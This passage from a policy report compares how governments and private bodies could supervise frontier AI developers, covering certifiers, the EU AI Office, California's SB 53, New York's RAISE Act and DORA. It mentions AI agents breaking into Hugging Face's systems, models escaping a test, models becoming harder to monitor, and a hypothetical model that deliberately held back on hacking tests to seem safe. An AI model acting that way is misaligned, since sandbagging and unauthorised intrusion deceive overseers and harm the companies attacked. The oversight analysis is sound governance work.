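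Accounting offers a precedent for this separation. According to Gadinis, the profession set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards, and it remained a club for about 25 years. It changed after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, with auditors to check that developers follow its standards. But the accountants gave up control only under pressure from a public agency, which suggests AI companies would need similar pressure.

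In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, Steele (2026) argues that a self-regulatory organisation can have a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. Steele, a former Treasury official, also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. FINRA fits this argument because the SEC can overrule it, but the September accord does not, because no public body has the power to correct a lenient auditor.

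### Private certifiers and private regulators

Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, would rely on competing private certifiers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the following exchange:

1. The government authorises and oversees private bodies, as many as it thinks useful.
2. A developer that wants to take part shows one of them that it meets a heightened standard of care.
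3. In return, the law protects the developer from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over harm, when customers misuse its models.

Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies would try out different standards and ways of checking them. A private body could also help developers share safety information that antitrust law might stop them from sharing directly. The liability protection in his proposal would cover only misuse by customers, so it would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, where the agents were the company's own.

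The plan is voluntary, so it works only if developers value the protection. The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets. If a customer's misuse had a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the protection would be worth at most $200 million to the developer, because it can lose only its assets. If certification required a $500 million safeguard, the developer would do better to stay out. The incentive is therefore weakest for the largest disasters. If the developer did take part and the certifier had been too lenient, the victims would have lost their claim against the developer.

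Regulatory markets, an idea from the law professor Gillian Hadfield, would instead make participation compulsory. The government would set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could lose their licences if they failed to achieve the outcomes.

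Government oversight of private regulators works best when officials can see the outcomes. Suppose a lenient regulator has three clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a strict regulator's clients each have a tenth of that risk. After ten years, the lenient regulator would still have a 97 percent chance of a clean record. Officials could not use results alone to tell which regulator was stricter, so they would have to examine how each one worked, which would require them to understand the developers too.

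In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) combines regulatory markets with a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they had built and tested each model, and what they knew about its risks. Business customers would face penalties if they bought an unregistered model, so officials could quickly halt a model's sale by suspending its registration. The register would give the government some of the expertise it needs to judge private regulators, and a way to stop a model without relying on them.

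### When the examined company pays

Assessors can give more favourable results when the companies they assess pay them, as happened with credit ratings. Investors originally paid rating agencies to judge whether a borrower would repay. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it was the only one charging borrowers, but the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too.

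The problem was much worse in the years before 2008. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks that sold bundles of mortgages needed top ratings and could take their business to whichever agency offered them. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of them. Poor models of house prices also contributed. But like those ratings, Ball's certificates would have legal value, which would give developers a similar reason to look for a lenient certifier.

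Changing who pays verifiers can help make their reports more accurate. In Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment there in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the fund.

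The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of their own company's designs on its behalf, and from 2009 Boeing managed its own unit for this work. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's new flight-control software wrongly pushed the nose down. The pilot judged that this would have been catastrophic in flight.

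A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the result but did not tell the agency. The same software later contributed to the two fatal 737 MAX crashes. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

The FAA could not easily have done without Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft best. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA, but it required the agency to approve each of them and banned managers from interfering with their work. A developer's safety staff could similarly run tests for a supervisor if they could report directly to officials and the officials repeated some of the tests.

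### Government examiners and accredited verifiers

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would add private verifiers only gradually. It separates compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its own safety framework, from adequacy, meaning whether that framework meets federal standards. The government would always judge adequacy. Compliance checks could move to accredited verifiers in three phases, separately for each of five areas of risk, such as hacking and loss of control:

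1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. The government and a verifier chosen by the developer both examine the developer.
3. Two verifiers examine the developer, which chooses one of them while the government assigns the other. The government still carries out a share of all examinations.

An area would move to the next phase only after an official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough capable verifiers existed. If they never appeared, government examiners would continue their work. The group expects the government to keep enough expertise but perhaps not enough staff to examine every developer continuously.

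The blueprint has several protections against the problems at the rating agencies and Boeing. Developers' fees would go through a government-run fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and the law would restrict job moves between them and developers. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review. Unlike in Ball's plan, passing an examination would never protect a developer from lawsuits. Verifiers would lose any early legal protection as the government came to rely on them.

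The cap on income may be hard to apply with so few developers. Suppose there are six developers, every contract is worth the same, and a verifier may earn at most 25 percent of its income from any one developer. A verifier with no other customers then needs at least four developers as clients. The second phase has only six contracts in each area of risk, enough for one such verifier, and the third phase has twelve, enough for three. The government would have to set a looser cap or look for verifiers with other business, such as testing software for banks.

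The fund stops a developer from withholding a fee, but the developer still chooses one of its verifiers and can pick a different one next time, so that verifier still has an incentive to please the developer. The government-assigned verifier is therefore an important check, and the plan would be stronger if it introduced that verifier in the second phase.

### Which arrangements count as supervision

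Private staff can do much of the work of supervision, as long as public officials can look for themselves and decide what happens next.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Who can stop an activity | Who oversees the examiners | Supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Guaranteed by law | The agency | Politicians and courts | Yes |
| Body with FINRA's powers | Its members | Guaranteed by law | The body, subject to public review | A public agency and courts | Yes, together with that agency |
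| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Mostly the industry | Models that developers submit | Nobody | Its board and the government | No |
| September accord | Each developer | Whatever the developer allows | The developer | The developer's board | No |
| Ball's certification | Developers | A condition of certification | Nobody | The government | No |
| Hadfield's market and register | Developers | Set by law and the regulator's licence | The government, by suspending registration | The government | Only if officials can also examine developers |
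| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Developers, through a public fund | Guaranteed by law | The government | The government and courts | Yes |

Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School reached a similar division of labour by comparing five existing systems, including US securities regulation and Swiss anti-money-laundering supervision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the main findings. Delegation suits limited, technically specialised tasks, while public bodies should be directly involved where a task requires coercion and strong public accountability. A mixed arrangement is useful where expertise and legal authority must be combined. A government that delegates also takes on "meta-supervision", the job of checking that the private supervisors are competent and independent.

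A private verifier could reasonably test whether a frontier model helps a novice make a weapon, using a method that officials had approved. Officials should decide whether the remaining risk justifies delaying a release. They would also need to examine some developers themselves, because an agency that only read verifiers' reports would gradually lose the ability to tell a good report from a bad one.

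## How close current laws come to supervision

The European Union can demand a frontier developer's test results, California collects safety reports, and in June the US Commerce Department in effect forced Anthropic to take two models offline. But no government yet has a team that monitors a developer year-round, with the legal right to inspect the company and the authority to act on what it finds. The table compares six arrangements.

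| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What non-public information officials can demand | What officials can order | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | Documents, answers to questions, access to models and source code | Repairs, limits on sale, withdrawal, fines | A small unit |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for large companies | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Nothing directly, though the attorney general can sue for penalties | No number in the law |
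| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Similar reports, plus a registration statement | New reporting rules, with penalties mostly through the courts | A new office, no number in the law |
| US federal government | Companies that volunteer, and exporters of controlled technology | No regular reports | Export licences, with immediate effect | A testing centre with a budget of $15 million |
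| UK AI Security Institute | Companies that volunteer | Nothing | Nothing | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Technology suppliers critical to finance, so far no specialist AI developer | Documents and on-site inspections | Recommendations, and penalties for refusing to cooperate | Joint teams from financial regulators |

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. All of these companies must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the office could only ask companies to cooperate.

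It gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a sequence of increasingly forceful steps:

1. The office can require a provider to hand over documents and other information about a model.
2. If the answers are not enough, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must give access, including to source code.
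3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the provider to fix the problem. In the most extreme case it can make the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

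The office also has milder options, such as holding a formal dialogue with a provider before an evaluation or an order. The Commission can make the promises a company offers in that dialogue legally binding. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers for concerns that these don't resolve. The office can also choose which companies to examine more closely. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

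On paper, the office has both elements of supervision. It can act on a serious risk as well as on a breach, which gives it more discretion than an agency that only enforces written rules. But it gets information mostly through written requests. It has no right to sit in on a developer's meetings, question its engineers or work on its premises, so it would find it hard to learn anything that isn't written down.

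The office can also do little about what a company does before it sells anything. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop an American developer from using it for research in California.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

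Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU AI Office wrote to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests in October. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, and some of the questions concerned the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

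*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A bank supervisor might ask a question like that, because it is about a worrying trend and doesn't depend on anyone having broken a rule.

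The office has not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urge EU leaders to make sure the office uses these powers if the answers are unsatisfactory. The groups also want the office to be able to verify what companies tell it about computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

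The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that penalties could take a long time. Those platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, but it did not fine the company until December 2025. Christoph argues that the early cases were still useful, because platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. Early cases may have the same effect on AI developers, but two years is far too long to wait for a decision on whether a new model is safe to use.

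The AI Office is also short of people. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked on research and on helping European companies use AI. Christoph calls the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than the 45 to 120 people needed for full teams at three to six American developers, based on the banking ratio, but the EU's threshold covers many more companies.

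### The duty to report incidents

The EU's reporting duty covers "serious incidents", which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI criticises this definition because legislators wrote it for AI products with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

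Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, one of the year's most alarming AI incidents, although the company did report it. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The attack might have counted as serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects here, and the agents damaged none.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice does the same. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives reporting deadlines of five days for such a breach, two for disrupting critical infrastructure and ten for a death. But the guidelines and the code are not binding, and a court could read the law more narrowly.

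It is also unclear which models the duty covers. The Act applies to models on the EU market, but most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. The stronger legal argument that OpenAI had to report the attack rests on Sol's part in it. If every agent had used the internal model, the company might have had no duty to report to the office. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the wider question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

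The office can partly make up for a missing report by asking questions, but only about incidents it has heard of. In Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in touch with OpenAI, though the company had filed no formal report.

The institute wants the Commission to clarify that the duty covers attacks by a model, and near misses that reveal a greater risk. It would extend the duty to internal models whose actions affect the EU. It also suggests more leniency for companies that report, as aviation regulators offer. Leniency would help most where the office had a good chance of finding the incident anyway, but it currently has little chance of finding incidents that involve internal models.

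### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun to. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
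- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

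SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety measures and then holds it to what it publishes. This avoids the difficulty of writing detailed rules for a new technology, but it also lets a company make promises that are easy to keep.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, takes a more favourable view. Its title describes the theory behind the law. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check what the developers say. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence that later laws can use, which makes it a version of learning before restricting.

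According to the Carnegie report, much still depends on how California implements the law. Officials have to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports need attention first. The report also finds that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. California must also prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so California's early choices may influence theirs.

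So far California has mostly had to trust developers rather than verify their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so officials would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's difficulty in getting records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack supports the complaint.

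The Institute for Law & AI found that even the reports SB 53 requires leave large gaps. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it caused death or injury. A report need only include the date of the incident, the reason it is reportable, any link to internal use, and a short description. The emergency office can't use SB 53 to require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The summaries about internal use have a worse flaw. They cover only the assessments a developer has chosen to make, so a developer that assesses its models less carefully has less to report.

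California is already changing its approach to AI regulation. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order directs state agencies to recommend changes to existing law, including a broader definition of a reportable incident. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revives the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

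The institute's proposed amendments would bring California much closer to supervision. The emergency office could demand records and testimony after an incident, make a developer investigate particular questions, and examine the systems involved with outside experts. Large developers would send risk reports every quarter and an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially. Officials would know far more, but the amendments wouldn't let them delay a project or order a repair. They would still have to persuade the company, go to court or publish their findings.

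### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's SB 53, and they removed the ban. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and send the state reports much like those California requires.

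New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the EU's or California's. Suppose a developer confirms on 1 March that its AI agents have broken into another company's computers, an incident reportable in all three jurisdictions. The developer must report it to New York within 72 hours, by 4 March. The EU's deadline is 6 March and California's is 16 March, unless lives are in danger.

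The more interesting difference is that reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises New York's banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and help pay for it, and the office can write further reporting rules. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The department has experience handling confidential files and questioning reluctant companies. It also has connections with other regulators. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI reports securely between states. But the RAISE Act does not let the department examine a developer as it examines a bank. The new office could use its rules to ask for fuller reports,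 though a court might then have to decide the limits of the office's authority. The office would need a new law to stop a dangerous project.

### The US federal government

Federal officials rely mostly on what companies agree to show them. President Trump's June framework for examining models before release is voluntary, and the September accord leaves audits to the companies and their boards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does much of the government's testing. Its $15 million budget would pay for about 37 people at $400,000 each, fewer than the lowest estimate of the staff a supervisor would need.

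Export controls are binding and take effect quickly, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic did. But no federal law requires frontier developers to report regularly on their safety tests or internal models, so Commerce must rely on intelligence, companies' cooperation, or tips like the one from Amazon.

Developers briefly had a broader duty to report to the federal government. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that the government had mostly used this power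 for one-off surveys of an industry, and that continuous reporting was unusual. Critics questioned whether the requirement was legal, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had settled the question. A later president can always revoke a reporting duty that rests on an executive order.

Several bills before Congress or in draft would change current law. The draft SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers, the superintelligence ban would create a new department, and other bills focus on liability for what AI agents do. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of concern about AI, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

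A federal law could also weaken oversight. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and foreign laws have converged on a few measures, including safety frameworks and risk assessments, which could be a model for Congress. The administration wants a national law that overrides state laws. If this law only required developers to publish a safety framework, they would have a single set of rules, but the reports to California and New York might stop.

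### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. It is part of a government department, and it tests frontier models with the developers' permission. Its staff have examined models from several leading companies before release, so it may well know more about testing AI than any of the regulators in the table. But it can't demand access to a model, see a company's records without permission or delay a launch. If it finds a serious weakness, it can tell the developer and the government.

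An advantage of this arrangement is that developers may be franker with testers who cannot punish them, as Anthropic was franker in its private risk report. But a developer can withdraw at any time, and is most likely to when the testers want to see something embarrassing. A supervisor could take over the institute's methods and specialists fairly easily, but it would need authority from Parliament.

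### Oversight through the financial system

Financial regulators could also reach AI developers through the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. The act has applied since January 2025 and is meant to keep banks and insurers running when their technology fails. European authorities can designate a technology company as critical if many financial firms depend on it and would struggle to replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

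At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the test in future. Marc Andries, who helps direct the scheme, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They may be interested because a bank would find it easier to rely on a supplier that regulators already oversee. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also describes the inclusion of AI developers as a possibility. The authorities have set no timetable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

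DORA's information powers are closer to a bank supervisor's than the AI Office's are. Each designated company has a lead overseer that can demand documents, investigate and inspect the company's premises. If the company refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover every day for up to six months. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is up to about $550,000 a day, or roughly $100 million over six months.

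But the overseer can only recommend changes. If it finds that a developer has no good plan for keeping its models running after a cyber attack, it can recommend that the developer make one, and the developer can decline if it explains why. Regulators can then warn the banks that use its models and, as a last resort, make them stop using the models. That could be a strong threat to a developer with many bank customers, but it wouldn't restrict anything else the developer does.

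The scheme's reach is also in doubt. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, found that the authorities had designated some companies' EU subsidiaries, and that the authorities' control over the large cloud providers could still be limited. The same problem could arise with AI developers whose headquarters and main research teams are in America.

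DORA's purpose is narrow too. An overseer would care whether a model is reliable enough for a bank and what happens if the model goes offline, but would have little reason to ask whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the work, such as checking a developer's security, overlaps with what a frontier AI supervisor would do, and financial regulators would learn how AI companies operate. But DORA could not replace a supervisor with a mandate for catastrophic risks.

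### Information without authority, and the reverse

Designation under DORA would be the clearest case of regulators having power to get information but not much authority to act on it. Officials in California and New York have weaker information powers. They receive private reports but have little power to follow them up or stop what worries them. By contrast, the US Commerce Department can block access to a model within hours, but the federal government has no regular view inside the companies. Britain's institute has expertise but no legal power to demand information or to act.

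The EU's AI Office is the only body in the table with substantial amounts of both, so it is the closest to a supervisor. Its powers centre on models that companies sell in Europe, but some of the most serious dangers arise inside the companies before they sell a model.

In the hypothetical Alder case, supervisors learned that an unreleased model had held back on its hacking tests, in time to delay the research agents due to start in April. Under today's laws, the AI Office might not have been able to ask about a model that was not on the market, and would have had no particular reason to. California might have received a summary of Alder's risk assessment after the agents had started work, and the model's score of 12 out of 50 would have looked reassuring. New York's reports would have the same weakness.

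The Commerce Department might have tried another export letter if Alder had foreign employees, but nobody would have told the department about the score. The British testers had a better chance of spotting the problem, but only if Alder invited them to test the model before April. Even then, Alder would have decided whether to act on their findings.
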